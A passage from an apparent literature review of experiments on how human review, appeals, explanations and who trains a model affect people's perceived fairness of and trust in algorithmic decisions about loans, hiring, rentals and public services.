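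Horvath and colleagues predicted that more human involvement in decisions would make people more tolerant of a system's other faults, including private development, but they found little evidence of this. If having a human at decision time made people stop caring about who trained the system, the penalty for a private developer should have shrunk as the human share of the decision grew. The result therefore counts against the idea that human involvement at decision time can substitute for involvement in training. It does so only moderately, because all three developers are human organisations, so the experiment varied only which people developed the system. The contrast at decision time was also weak. Even when the algorithm made the whole decision, the description mentioned an administrator who processed the application, so a reader could imagine an official at work in every version.

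A recent American experiment covers more of the ways people can take part at each stage. In *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, Haim and Yogev (2025) asked 1,213 adults to judge five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme, with the proposals varying in nine respects. They expected in-house development, stakeholder engagement, human involvement, oversight and explanations to improve people's views. They single out an explanation of the decision, the option of a hearing, notice, and human involvement in the decision as making an algorithm more acceptable. All four concern the individual case, as the theory of process control would predict. The policy area made the most difference to acceptability and fairness, so findings from any single scenario should be generalised with caution.

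### Crowd workers who had just passed or failed

Participants in all these experiments judged procedures that had not been applied to them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, led people to believe that an algorithm had just judged them. They recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk and told them that the site was testing a new algorithm for awarding its Masters qualification, which gives workers access to exclusive and often better-paid tasks. Participants read how the algorithm had been developed and how often it made mistakes about different groups. They then entered their worker ID and learned whether they had passed. The researchers assigned the results at random and told participants so at the end. After excluding 11 people who failed an attention check, they had 579 responses.

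The descriptions varied the human role at both stages. At decision time, either the algorithm's decision was final or staff considered it case by case. At training time, the builder was an in-house team of computer scientists, a mixed team of computer scientists and other staff, or an outside company that specialised in software for assessing applicants. The algorithm had either learned patterns from data or followed rules provided by domain experts within the organisation. Participants rated fairness using six statements, each on a seven-point scale.

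None of these human contributions significantly raised perceived fairness. Staff review added 0.09 points (95% confidence interval about −0.13 to 0.31). The mixed team scored 0.20 points above the outside company, a difference that could also be due to chance, and expert-written rules scored slightly below machine learning. The descriptions of how the algorithm was developed and used, together with how much the organisation published about it, explained less than 1% of the variation in perceived fairness. Failing the test lowered perceived fairness by 1.04 points, and the confidence interval for staff review rules out the possibility that review, as described, made up for even a third of that drop.

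The effect of review on perceived fairness was 0.42 points smaller for participants who failed than for those who passed, a difference just short of statistical significance. People who fail might be expected to benefit most from a reviewer, because they want the decision changed. One possible reason for the result is that participants who failed had no sign that anyone had reviewed their case. They received a message that the algorithm had processed their work history and that the result was negative, and they had no way to reply. Under Thibaut and Walker's theory, a reviewer whom workers cannot address gives them no voice and so should add nothing to perceived fairness.

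Wang and colleagues suggest that their descriptions may have been too weak. Participants had to answer quiz questions about them correctly before continuing, so they must have read them, but they may not have believed them or known what difference a procedure would make. Participants also disagreed about whether human involvement was good. One wrote that the process needed human oversight to be fairer, and another thought it somewhat fair because no Amazon employee could introduce human error. If some people see a reviewer as a safeguard and others as a source of bias, their reactions can cancel out in the average.

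The effect of who built the algorithm depended on its error rates. Half the participants saw error rates between 6.2% and 6.5% for every group, while the other half saw very unequal rates, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. When an outside company had built the algorithm, unequal error rates lowered perceived fairness by about 1.07 points, as much as failing the test did. They lowered it by about 0.10 points when in-house computer scientists had built it, and had no effect when the mixed team had. When the error rates were similar, participants who passed rated the outside company's algorithm about 0.6 points fairer than the in-house scientists' algorithm. These opposite effects largely cancel in the average, which is why the builder seemed not to matter overall.

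This interaction is far stronger evidence than the one behind the "somewhere" claim. It was one of ten tested in the same analysis, but its p-value is below 0.001, so it remains significant after correction for the number of tests. Wang and colleagues think participants may have assumed that an in-house team had good reasons for unequal error rates, such as maximising overall accuracy, while an outside company might not have workers' interests at heart. In the model of ability, benevolence and integrity, this would mean that people assumed benevolence in the in-house team but not in the outside company. That assumption may be misplaced, because people objected less to the in-house algorithm even though it was wrong about women four times as often as about men, just as the outside company's was.

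### Illegal holiday rentals

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied a system that Amsterdam had planned but not put into use. It was meant to help officials investigate reports of homes let illegally to tourists. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, first interviewed 21 people in Europe and North America who let out their own properties and so might be flagged by such a system.

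The interviewees thought mostly about human involvement at the time of the decision. When judging the decision-maker's ability, 19 of the 21 considered how the work was divided between the AI and civil servants, and eight said that a civil servant could correct the AI's errors. Only three wanted to know about human involvement in the training data or the system's development. Ashoori and Weisz, by contrast, found that the trainer mattered more than the decider, but they told every participant who had trained the model, while the interviewees had to think of the question themselves. People may care about trainers only when a description mentions them. In that case, an organisation that improves how it trains its system gets little credit unless it tells people.

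The researchers then ran an experiment with 223 people. In the hybrid version, the AI screened reports, and a civil servant evaluated its output and decided whether to send the owner a warning. In the fully automated version, the warning followed from the AI's determination. The experiment also varied two design choices. The model either estimated a probability or checked whether the property met certain conditions, and its data came from either a public registry or camera footage. The experiment therefore compares having a human at decision time with the kind of decisions that trainers make, but it doesn't vary who the trainers are.

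Involving a civil servant made a large difference. Whether the process was hybrid or automated accounted for 32% of the variation in perceived ability, 18% in perceived benevolence and 24% in perceived integrity, though the researchers had not planned to test integrity. On a scale from −3 to 3, perceived benevolence averaged −1.68 for the automated process and −0.49 for the hybrid one, which was still below the midpoint.

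Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a significant effect on perceived integrity, the outcome the researchers had planned to test them on. This was surprising because 20 of the 21 people interviewed had judged integrity by the basis for the decision, often asking which rule they had broken. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect of the model type might depend on the data source, but its p-value of 0.04 would not have met the threshold of 0.007 that the researchers set for their main tests.

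Yurrita and colleagues also used mediation analysis to investigate why the hybrid process seemed fairer. This method splits the effect of one variable on another into a part that runs through a third variable and a part that does not. Participants rated the hybrid process 1.25 points fairer than the automated one on a seven-point scale. They also rated it as more able, and people who rated ability higher tended to rate fairness higher. Multiplying these two relationships gives an indirect effect through ability of 1.40 points. This exceeds the whole 1.25-point difference, so nothing is left for the human to add by any other route, which the researchers call complete mediation. The same calculation for integrity gives 1.23 points, almost the whole difference.

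Ability and integrity cannot each explain the whole difference. Their indirect effects add up to more than twice the total effect, which can happen because they come from separate analyses of overlapping ratings. The experiment randomly assigned people to a hybrid or an automated process, but it could not randomly assign their beliefs about the decision-maker. Someone with a good general impression of the process might rate it highly for ability, integrity and fairness alike. The safest reading is that people who thought the hybrid process fairer also thought it more competent and principled. In an analysis that included beliefs about ability, integrity and benevolence, benevolence made no significant contribution to fairness ratings. This fits poorly with the idea that a reviewer helps mainly by showing care, although the civil servant in this scenario never spoke to the owner.

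### Why the results differ

In Ashoori and Weisz's experiment, who made the decision accounted for less than 1% of the variation in trustworthiness, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment, human review had no detectable effect. In Yurrita and colleagues' experiment, who decided mattered more than anything else the researchers varied. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that the human's role explains the difference. Their civil servant made the decision with advice from an AI, whereas Wang and colleagues' staff considered a decision the algorithm had already made, and participants were not told that the staff could change it. This plausibly explains the gap between those two experiments, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Ashoori and Weisz's judge and chef also had the final say, with an AI to advise them, and made little difference.

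The number of facts competing for participants' attention may also matter. Ashoori and Weisz presented the decider as one of several items in a list, most of which were about what people could find out. Yurrita and colleagues varied only three things and added a diagram of the process and a worked example, so participants could hardly miss the civil servant. Their study is therefore the better test of whether people can respond to a human decision-maker, though Ashoori and Weisz's may better show how much weight people give to the human when they also have other information.

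Participants trusted the process less when the case was about a prison sentence than when it was about dinner, and they brought up empathy or morality only in the prison case. But the effect of who made the decision did not depend consistently on which case it was. Some participants wanted a judge who could show leniency, while others wanted to avoid the judge's personal biases.

Only Wang and colleagues gave participants a result of their own. Yurrita and colleagues told their story in the third person so that a favourable or unfavourable outcome wouldn't influence the ratings. Wang and colleagues' participants passed or failed at random in both the reviewed and the unreviewed groups, so the outcome alone can't explain the null result. But it could have drawn their attention away from the procedure. A worker who has just failed may think mainly about the failure, while an onlooker has only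 the procedure to judge. If so, experiments with onlookers will overstate how much a reviewer reassures people like the courier.

The studies also measure different things. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a survey of 83 studies of trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all. Ashoori and Weisz asked about trust in a process, and Wang and colleagues asked about the fairness of a process and its decisions. Yurrita and colleagues asked 17 questions about the decision-maker's character before asking one question about fairness. Their benevolence and integrity questions came from research on human managers, which favors a process with a person in it. Participants had also spent several minutes thinking and writing about who was deciding before they reached the fairness question. Repeating the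 experiment with the fairness question first would show how much of the 1.25-point difference depends on these earlier steps.

The experiments' differing results on the training stage come from different comparisons. Ashoori and Weisz compared data scientists with automated training, Wang and colleagues compared in-house teams with an outside company, and Yurrita and colleagues compared types of model and data. A null result for one of these comparisons is not evidence about the others. None of the three described a system trained with help from the people it judges, so they don't show whether consulting people like the courier would make her trust the result.

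## Scenario experiments and surveys that vary the human role at one stage

The civil servant in the Amsterdam experiment and the staff who reviewed crowd workers' results differed in how much work they did and how much power they had. Researchers who vary the human role at only one stage can describe these differences in finer steps and compare more people at each one.

### From full discretion to none

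Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described three public decisions to 1,598 American workers on Mechanical Turk. A police officer decides whether to order body searches of everyone in a small area, a school board decides which students to admit, and an immigration officer decides where to place refugees so that they are likely to find work. Each participant read about the same procedure in all three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7, without learning how any case turned out.

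In one of the four procedures, the official analysed the case and decided alone. In another, an algorithm decided and the official could not override it. In the other two, the official saw the algorithm's assessment and had the final say. Under thorough review, the official always carried out a separate analysis before deciding. Under occasional review, the official usually relied on the algorithm alone and only sometimes carried out a separate analysis.

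| Procedure | Policing | School admission | Refugee placement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm with thorough review | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm with occasional review | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Thorough review scored highest in every setting, although its lead over the school board deciding alone could be due to chance. The effects are small. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach report an effect size of only *r* = 0.155 even for the gap between thorough review and full automation, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Participants' ratings also fell by 0.27 points between their first scenario and their third, about as much as the difference between an official deciding alone and an algorithm deciding alone.

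Occasional review is probably closest to what a busy organisation can manage. It scored 0.20 points above full automation, just over a third of the gain from thorough review. Participants gave that rating knowing that the official usually followed the algorithm. If a bank tells customers only that "a member of our team was involved", they have to guess how thorough the review was. The bank might then seem fairer than if it described the review honestly, but the experiment did not test vague wording.

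Participants also rated how accurate they expected each procedure to be. Thorough review received the highest rating, which explained a considerable part of its lead over the official alone. Expected accuracy did not explain the dislike of full automation, because participants thought the algorithm was about as accurate as the official (4.83 and 4.90) but still less fair.

In policing, an officer deciding alone scored no better than the algorithm. The researchers suggest that police violence, including the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced trust in officers. The effect of human involvement on perceived fairness therefore depends on how people view that kind of official, as well as how they view machines.

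Kern, Gerdon and colleagues (2022), in *Humans versus machines*, found a similar ranking in a much more representative sample. They used a panel whose organisers pick members at random from people living in Germany and lent computers to many who had none. In July 2021, 3,930 members each rated the fairness of four short scenarios on a four-point scale. One concerned a bank, one an employer, one a prison and one an employment agency.

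The descriptions differed in who compared the person with earlier cases and who made the decision. In the mainly human version, an employee did both, using information from a computer program. In the recommendation version, the program made the comparison and recommended a decision, and the employee then decided. In the automated version, the program did both.

On average, respondents thought an algorithm's recommendation followed by a human decision was about as fair as a mainly human decision, and full automation was less fair than either. They objected to full automation most strongly in decisions about jobs and early release from prison. They objected less in banking, where they thought a recommendation followed by a human decision was fairer than a mainly human decision. If the courier shares these views, she will care less about who decides on her loan than about who decides on a job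 application.

Respondents also thought a procedure somewhat less fair if the program used information about the person from the internet. A trainer chooses the data, and respondents reacted to that choice even though the description did not mention a trainer. But many respondents may have been reporting whether the procedure seemed all right to them, rather than judging fairness in a strict sense. Kern and colleagues asked separately how acceptable each procedure was, and those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the fairness ratings.

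### A bank employee who checks the doubtful cases

In an earlier study by some of the researchers behind the Amsterdam experiment, human oversight did not raise perceived fairness. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had refused a loan for a house or a holiday. The process was either fully automated or overseen by a bank employee when the algorithm's confidence was low. The descriptions also varied whether Kim received an explanation and whether Kim could appeal.

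Participants judged the fairness of the procedure on seven questions drawn from the theories of Thibaut and Walker and of Leventhal. The employee's involvement explained less than 1% of the variation in their answers (p = 0.95). The results were about seven times as likely if oversight had no effect as if it had one (a Bayes factor of about 7), and this did not depend on whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

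This employee did much less than the officials in most of the other experiments. An employee who sees only low-confidence cases may never have looked at Kim's file, so the role resembles Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's occasional review, which raised perceived fairness by 0.20 points, or about an eighth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need more than 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Yurrita and colleagues had about 130 because they planned to detect effects of about half a standard deviation, so the two results are compatible. Oversight of this kind may help slightly, but far less than having a person consider every case.

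In their written comments, 75 of the 267 participants asked for more human involvement, whether or not their version included the employee, so some evidently did not regard the employee as enough. Others saw advantages that a human might reduce. Thirty-nine thought that an algorithm helps to remove human bias, and 47 liked the speed of a process without people.

The right to appeal had a much larger effect, explaining 14% of the variation in ratings of procedural fairness. This supports the prediction from Leventhal's criteria that a right to appeal will improve perceived fairness more than routine review does. But part of the effect comes from the measure itself, because one of its seven questions asks about correcting the decision. The right to appeal explained 46% of the variation in answers to that question alone.

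The study also compared two kinds of appeal, which comes close to testing whether people want a voice or a human. In one, Kim could object and send new information, and the original decision-maker, human or algorithm, would reconsider the application. In the other, a new human reviewer would decide afresh, but only from the information Kim had already provided. Thibaut and Walker's theory implies that the first appeal should seem fairer, because it lets Kim present evidence. Participants rated the two about equally fair. They thought both appeals gave Kim more say in the process than having no appeal, but still not much. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −0.81 with new information, −0.65 with a new reviewer and −1.84 without an appeal.

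### Job seekers and wrongful rejections

Appeals mattered more than oversight in the loan study, but oversight mattered more in a 2026 experiment with job seekers. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, researchers at the London School of Economics and Cornell University showed 1,919 Americans eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that participants would choose a system.

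| Change to the hiring system | Effect on choice |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Applicants can appeal to a human after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
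| Applicants receive a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

The results probably differ from those of the loan study partly because of the task. Job seekers compared two systems side by side, so they could easily see a difference in who decided, whereas each participant in the loan study read about only one process. The human in the hiring systems also made the final decision, while the bank employee only supervised.

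The researchers wanted to know why people value features such as appeals. Applicants might want an appeal because it can reverse a wrongful rejection, but they might also value it as a sign of respect. Both motives make a system with an appeal more attractive, so an experiment with a fixed error rate could not separate them. The researchers varied the error rate independently of the procedure, showing participants systems with appeals that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.

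Suppose that an applicant cares only about errors and expects an appeal to reverse four wrongful rejections in ten. Appeals would then reverse the wrongful rejections of four in every 100 qualified applicants under the most accurate system and twelve under the least accurate, so an appeal should matter three times as much to her under the latter. In the experiment, cutting wrongful rejections by 20 percentage points raised the probability that a system was chosen by 28.5 points, or about 1.4 points for each percentage point. At that rate, offering an appeal should raise the probability of choosing the most accurate system by roughly 6 points and the least accurate by roughly 17.

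The effect of offering an appeal barely changed with the error rate. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a change of up to five points in either direction as negligible, and the plausible range of the estimate for the appeal lay within that limit. It also lay within three points, as did the range for the option of a human evaluation from the start. The range for the bias audit lay only within five points.

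By the same rough conversion, a change of at most three points would mean that applicants expected appeals to reverse only about a tenth of wrongful rejections. Such weak appeals should add about three points on average, a fifth of the 15.6 points that the appeal actually added. Most of the appeal's value must therefore come from something other than error correction, unless applicants' beliefs about appeals vary with the error rate. The researchers say this could happen if people doubt that appeals work in a system that makes many mistakes, or if they take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate.

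People did not place more value on a human decision-maker when the system made more errors. Having a human decide added 28.5 points when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% was statistically significant in the main analysis but not in an alternative one, so it does not establish that people value human involvement less as errors increase.

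If the AI screens first, no human sees the applications it rejects, so those decisions are fully automated and a person can correct them only on appeal. Yet this arrangement kept about nine tenths of the advantage of having a human decide on every application, and the preference for the fuller human role did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. People seem to respond to the presence of a human decision-maker without working out whether that person would see their application.

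The experiment varied how often the AI was wrong, but participants never learned how often a human decision-maker or an appeal corrected a mistake. The results therefore do not show that job seekers would value a reviewer who corrects nothing. Giving participants these correction rates would be a more direct test.

### Reasons compared with a human signature

Organisations could also try to make their decisions seem fairer by explaining them. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, compared the effects of explanations and of a human decision-maker. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about an asylum seeker's transfer, a child's daycare place and admission to a master's programme. Some letters were signed by an official, while the others were unsigned and stated that the decision was entirely automated.

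The letters also differed in the reasons they gave. Some gave none, and some stated only that the authority had followed the regulations. Others set out the general criteria. The most detailed letters added either the cause of the particular decision or a counterfactual, meaning a change that would have led to a different result. For example, one mother read either that the daycare centres she had named had no places available or that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

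The table shows how many points fairer, on a seven-point scale, participants rated each kind of letter than an automated decision without reasons. The figures combine the estimates from the researchers' regression.

| Reasons in the letter | Automated decision | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 |
| Reference to applicable regulations | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| General criteria | 0.48 | 0.92 |
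| Criteria and a counterfactual | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Criteria and the cause in this case | 1.21 | 1.40 |

When the letter gave no reasons, replacing the machine with a human official raised perceived fairness by 0.58 points. Giving an individual reason for an automated decision raised it by about twice as much, so an automated decision with a reason seemed fairer than a human decision without one. Individual reasons also helped automated decisions more than human ones, which reduced the human official's advantage to about 0.2 points when both kinds of decision came with one. For refugees and university applicants, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

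The reference to applicable regulations raised perceived fairness by 0.30 points for automated decisions and 0.40 for human ones, although it gave the reader no information about the case. In the university scenario, it worked about as well as an individual reason if a human had signed the letter. Such references deserve some suspicion, because an organisation can evidently gain some perceived fairness from an uninformative sentence, as it can from a reviewer who does nothing.

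The human officials in this experiment appeared only as signatures and did not review an algorithm's output, so the results do not show how explanations compare with human review, such as a loan officer phoning the courier. The results suggest that organisations can regain much of the trust they lose by automating a decision if they explain each case.

In a newer study, researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (2026), explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. Perceived respect accounted for 61% to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, which supports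 Tyler and Lind's relational view. The court's use of AI was the same with and without the explanation, so the finding also weakens the argument that organisations need a human reviewer to show respect.

Explanations also made participants less inclined to appeal. Their intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 if they learned how the AI worked and 4.33 if they learned how it had reached its recommendation. Discouraging appeals is an improvement only if the people who give up would have lost them. Participants had no way of knowing whether the imaginary ruling was right, and a general account of how the AI worked reduced their intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the recommendation.

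People who know a decision has gone against them may not want a human to have made it. The six experiments in *For Me or Against Me?* (2024) concerned decisions about the participants themselves. Participants thought favourable decisions fairer than unfavourable ones, whoever had made them, but they thought an unfavourable decision fairer if it came from an AI, because they saw the AI as unemotional. The difference shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI's biases. This may help explain why the crowd workers who failed their test gained nothing from staff review. A job seeker choosing between systems can hope that a human will recognise her merits, but once she has been refused, the human is someone who has judged her unfavourably. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) still describes the evidence on whether people think humans or AI fairer as mixed, and one reason could be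 whether people are asked before or after they learn the outcome.

### Experts who choose what a model considers

Most experiments on human involvement in training study users, such as loan officers, who receive a system's advice and can ignore it. The courier is not a user in this sense. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, summarise earlier experiments by Jago in which an algorithm seemed more authentic if experts had helped to train it. Ashoori and Weisz similarly found that people prefer a model trained by data scientists. Neither Jago nor Ashoori and Weisz established whether people would act on such a preference.

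Kornowicz and Thommes tested this for one part of a trainer's job, the choice of input variables. They recruited 216 people in the UK and gave them 40 questions. Half were about whether a patient had cardiovascular disease, and half about whether the home team had won a football match. Participants saw twelve facts about each case and gave an answer. If a model's advice differed from their answer, they saw the advice and could change their answer. They earned £0.20 for each correct final answer.

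The model used only six of the twelve facts. About half the participants could choose whether an expert, an algorithm or both together would select the six. They chose both together 48% of the time, the expert 32% and the algorithm 20%. They clearly preferred the expert to the algorithm for heart disease (37% against 17%), but for football the difference could have been due to chance. This fits the ability, benevolence and integrity model of trust, since people presumably have more faith in a doctor's expertise than in a football pundit's.

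The researchers randomly assigned the other participants one of the three methods. All the models used the same six facts and gave the same advice, so only the description of how they had been made differed. Participants who relied more on the expert's model would therefore have been responding to its reputation rather than its quality.

Participants switched to the model's answer in 45% of disagreements. Neither the method of selection nor being able to choose it significantly affected how often they switched. The researchers' conclusion that users relied equally on all three is a little too strong, because the experiment rules out a large effect of expert involvement but could have missed a modest one. A rough conversion of their estimates suggests that people followed the expert's model about four percentage points more often than the algorithm's, with a margin of error from three points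 less often to eleven points more often. The subject had a much larger effect, and people switched about 18 points more often for heart disease than for football.

A preference for human trainers may thus be a poor predictor of whether an organisation's staff will use the system. Kornowicz and Thommes also cite an experiment by Cheng and Chouldechova in which letting users choose the learning algorithm made them less reluctant to rely on it, but letting them change the inputs did not. Involving users in training may therefore reduce their reluctance only if they control something that seems to matter.

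None of this shows how a human trainer affects the people a system judges. An officer who distrusts a model can ignore its score and learn from experience whether it is any good, but the courier can do neither. In the hiring experiment, the closest thing to human involvement outside the individual decision was the independent bias audit, which had about a quarter of the effect of a human decision-maker. Job seekers valued the audit, but they cared much more about who would decide on their application and what they could do after a rejection.

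### Explaining where a bias came from

Organisations can also tell the public what went wrong during training. Matthias Forstmann and Isabel Sonder, psychologists at the University of Zurich, studied how people react to such an explanation in a case of lending discrimination. Dolan (2026), in *A discriminating algorithm sparks less moral outrage than a human loan officer*, reports that their 310 participants were mostly university students in Switzerland. Each read about two versions of a bank that rated loan applications from one to five stars and passed only the best to its credit specialists. An employee assigned the stars in one version and an AI system in the other. In both, an outside audit had found that applicants with foreign-sounding names received fewer stars than others with comparable finances.

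Half the participants also read where the bias came from. The AI had learned from lending data from decades when people with migration backgrounds earned less and banks considered them less creditworthy. The employee had worked at the bank during those decades. Participants then rated their anger, outrage and disgust.

Participants felt less outrage at the AI than at the employee, and explaining how the AI had learned its bias reduced their outrage further. The lower outrage at the AI confirms an earlier finding from research on hiring. *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage* (2022) found that people were also less likely to hold a company legally liable if an algorithm had discriminated. This is likely because people look for a motive behind an unfair act, and it is hard to attribute a motive such as hatred to software.

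Yet the explanation gave participants no reason to trust the bank more. The applicants with foreign-sounding names still received fewer stars, and the bank had not promised to retrain the model or reconsider their applications. If anything, the explanation was evidence of a human failure at training time, because somebody chose those decades of data and nobody corrected for what they contained. Participants became more forgiving, though they could have directed their anger at the people who built the system. An explanation would be a better reason for trust if the bank also showed that it had repaired the model and closed the gap in ratings.

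Lower outrage doesn't necessarily mean greater trust, either. A customer can calmly conclude that a bank's model is biased and switch banks. Dolan points out that outrage leads people to boycott companies and demand new policies, so an explanation that calms the public could also reduce the pressure on a bank to fix its model. That effect is uncertain, because people may not act in line with the anger they report. *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments with more than 6,000 participants in which people gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans.

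### Imagined procedures and real ones

People who rate a scenario take its description as true. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants read that an officer would analyse every case in depth, and in the scenario the officer did. In a real bank, the same sentence might describe a reviewer who has 72 seconds for each file. A high rating therefore shows how people respond to a promise of careful review, but not whether the bank keeps the promise or whether the review makes decisions more accurate.

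Scenarios also leave out drawbacks such as delay. The job seekers could add an appeal to a hiring system without waiting longer for an answer, and they had to choose one of the two systems even if they disliked both. Their other answers suggest that people will put up with procedures they object to. On a five-point scale, they rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24, but the legitimacy of the practice at 2.85. An employer could easily mistake applications from people who need a job for evidence that they trust its system.

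Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend their method by citing research in which scenario studies predicted real behaviour well, particularly when participants compared options with different features. But each of their own participants read about only one degree of human involvement, so that defence applies better to the job-seeker experiment. Even in that experiment, stated preferences may not predict behaviour, since participants in Kornowicz and Thommes's study expressed a clear preference between methods and then relied on all of them to a similar extent.

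The people who rate scenarios are also a narrow group. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 early studies. Of the 30 that each took place in a single named country, 23 were American, five were European and two were Asian. The large German samples improve on this, but even a perfectly representative national sample contains few people who are waiting to hear about bail or a benefit claim. Kern and colleagues gave their respondents no role in the scenarios because they wanted to know what citizens think of these systems. Someone whose rent depends on the decision may care much more about whether a person reads her file, or may care only about getting the money.

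## Experiments in which people have something at stake

Ratings of hypothetical procedures are more informative when researchers can compare them with what people do with their own money. A few experiments allow this comparison, though most of them study people who use a system's advice rather than people subject to its decisions.

### A banker with the final say

For *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering letting its customers invest in personal loans. The customers would be the lenders, so the courier's counterpart here is the borrower. The researchers did not collect borrowers' views. The loans in the study were real loans from an online lending platform and had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted.

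Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans, using seven facts about each, such as the borrower's income and the interest rate. For loans outside the training data, the network correctly predicted whether the borrower would default 73% of the time. Then 27 experienced bankers each judged ten loans, once alone and once after seeing the network's risk rating, and earned €10 for a correct recommendation on either of two randomly drawn judgements. The bankers' judgements moved closer to the network's after they saw its rating, but their final recommendations still differed from it in 30% of cases. They were about three percentage points less accurate than the network, which could be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that the bankers did not compromise the quality of the advice. With so few bankers, however, the true effect on accuracy could be anything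 from a loss of roughly eight points to a gain of two.

For each of ten loans, the researchers gave customers the advice that the bankers had given most often, but told them it came from one banker who had worked with AI. Using the most common advice reduces the effect of individual bankers' mistakes, so customers probably received steadier advice than a single banker would give. The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans, and the two sets differed on two loans.

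Research assistants approached customers in two branches in autumn 2021, and the analysis included 130 of them. Each had €100 for every loan and decided whether to invest it, first without advice and then with it. At least one participant in ten would receive the actual result of one randomly drawn decision. One group learned that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI and made the final decision. A third group received the same advice as the second but learned only that it came from a banker.

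Yang and colleagues counted customers as following the advice if their final decision matched the recommendation. On the four loans where the AI and the banker gave identical advice, customers followed it 68% of the time when it came from the AI and 79% of the time when it came from the banker. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions, the banker's involvement raised the rate of following advice by 15.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 6 to 25). Customers who thought the banker had worked alone followed the advice about as often as those who knew about the AI, so they were evidently responding to the banker rather than to the idea that a banker and an AI together are better than either alone.

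### When following advice pays

Greater trust benefits customers only if the advice is good. Suppose a customer switches her decision to match the advice, and the advice is right in a share *q* of such cases. She corrects a mistake in those cases and makes one in the remaining 1 − *q*, so each switch gains her 2*q* − 1 right decisions on average. If *q* is 0.7, as it was for the ten loans overall, 15.5 extra matches in 100 decisions produce about six more right decisions. If *q* is 0.5, the extra trust gains her nothing, and below that it loses her money. Yang and colleagues likewise warn that a banker's presence could lead people to rely on poor advice.

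They report that the banker's involvement raised customers' payoffs by 45%, with nearly all of the gain on riskier loans. This probably overstates what the average customer gained, because the figure comes from a regression on the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives far more weight to avoiding a total loss than to earning a little extra. If a defaulted loan returned nothing, and customers kept €100 in eight of every 100 decisions where they would otherwise have lost everything, the regression would show the same 45% gain, but the average payoff would rise by only about €8.

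The customers' descriptions of their advisers also differed in more than the banker's presence, so the researchers ran an online version with money at stake, identical advice and the same stated accuracy of 70%. Among the 87 participants they analysed, involving the banker raised the share of decisions that followed the advice by 7 percentage points. Participants had guessed that a banker working alone would be right less than 70% of the time, so a belief that the banker was more accurate probably does not explain the increase.

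Yang and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to emotional trust, roughly how comfortable people feel relying on an adviser. They found that emotional trust played this role only among participants who were unsure of their own decisions. In the Amsterdam experiment on holiday rentals, by contrast, perceived ability explained the preference for a civil servant. The online experiment was not a strong test of that explanation, because answers to its three questions about trust in the adviser's competence were inconsistent with one another and the researchers had to drop one question.

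### The power to adjust a forecast

The banker acted on the customers' behalf, whereas *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) let participants intervene themselves. In the experiment, 292 people in Zurich, many of them students, predicted how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy. Before each of four rounds, they chose to receive recommendations from either a statistical model or another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers selected recommendations so that the two sources were always within two percentiles of each other.

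Participants who had to submit the recommendation unchanged chose the model 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often and were more confident in their predictions (48 versus 41 on a scale from 0 to 100). Being able to adjust the recommendation may not explain all of the 7-point difference, because participants who could do so received the source they had chosen only 60% of the time and so had less at stake in the choice.

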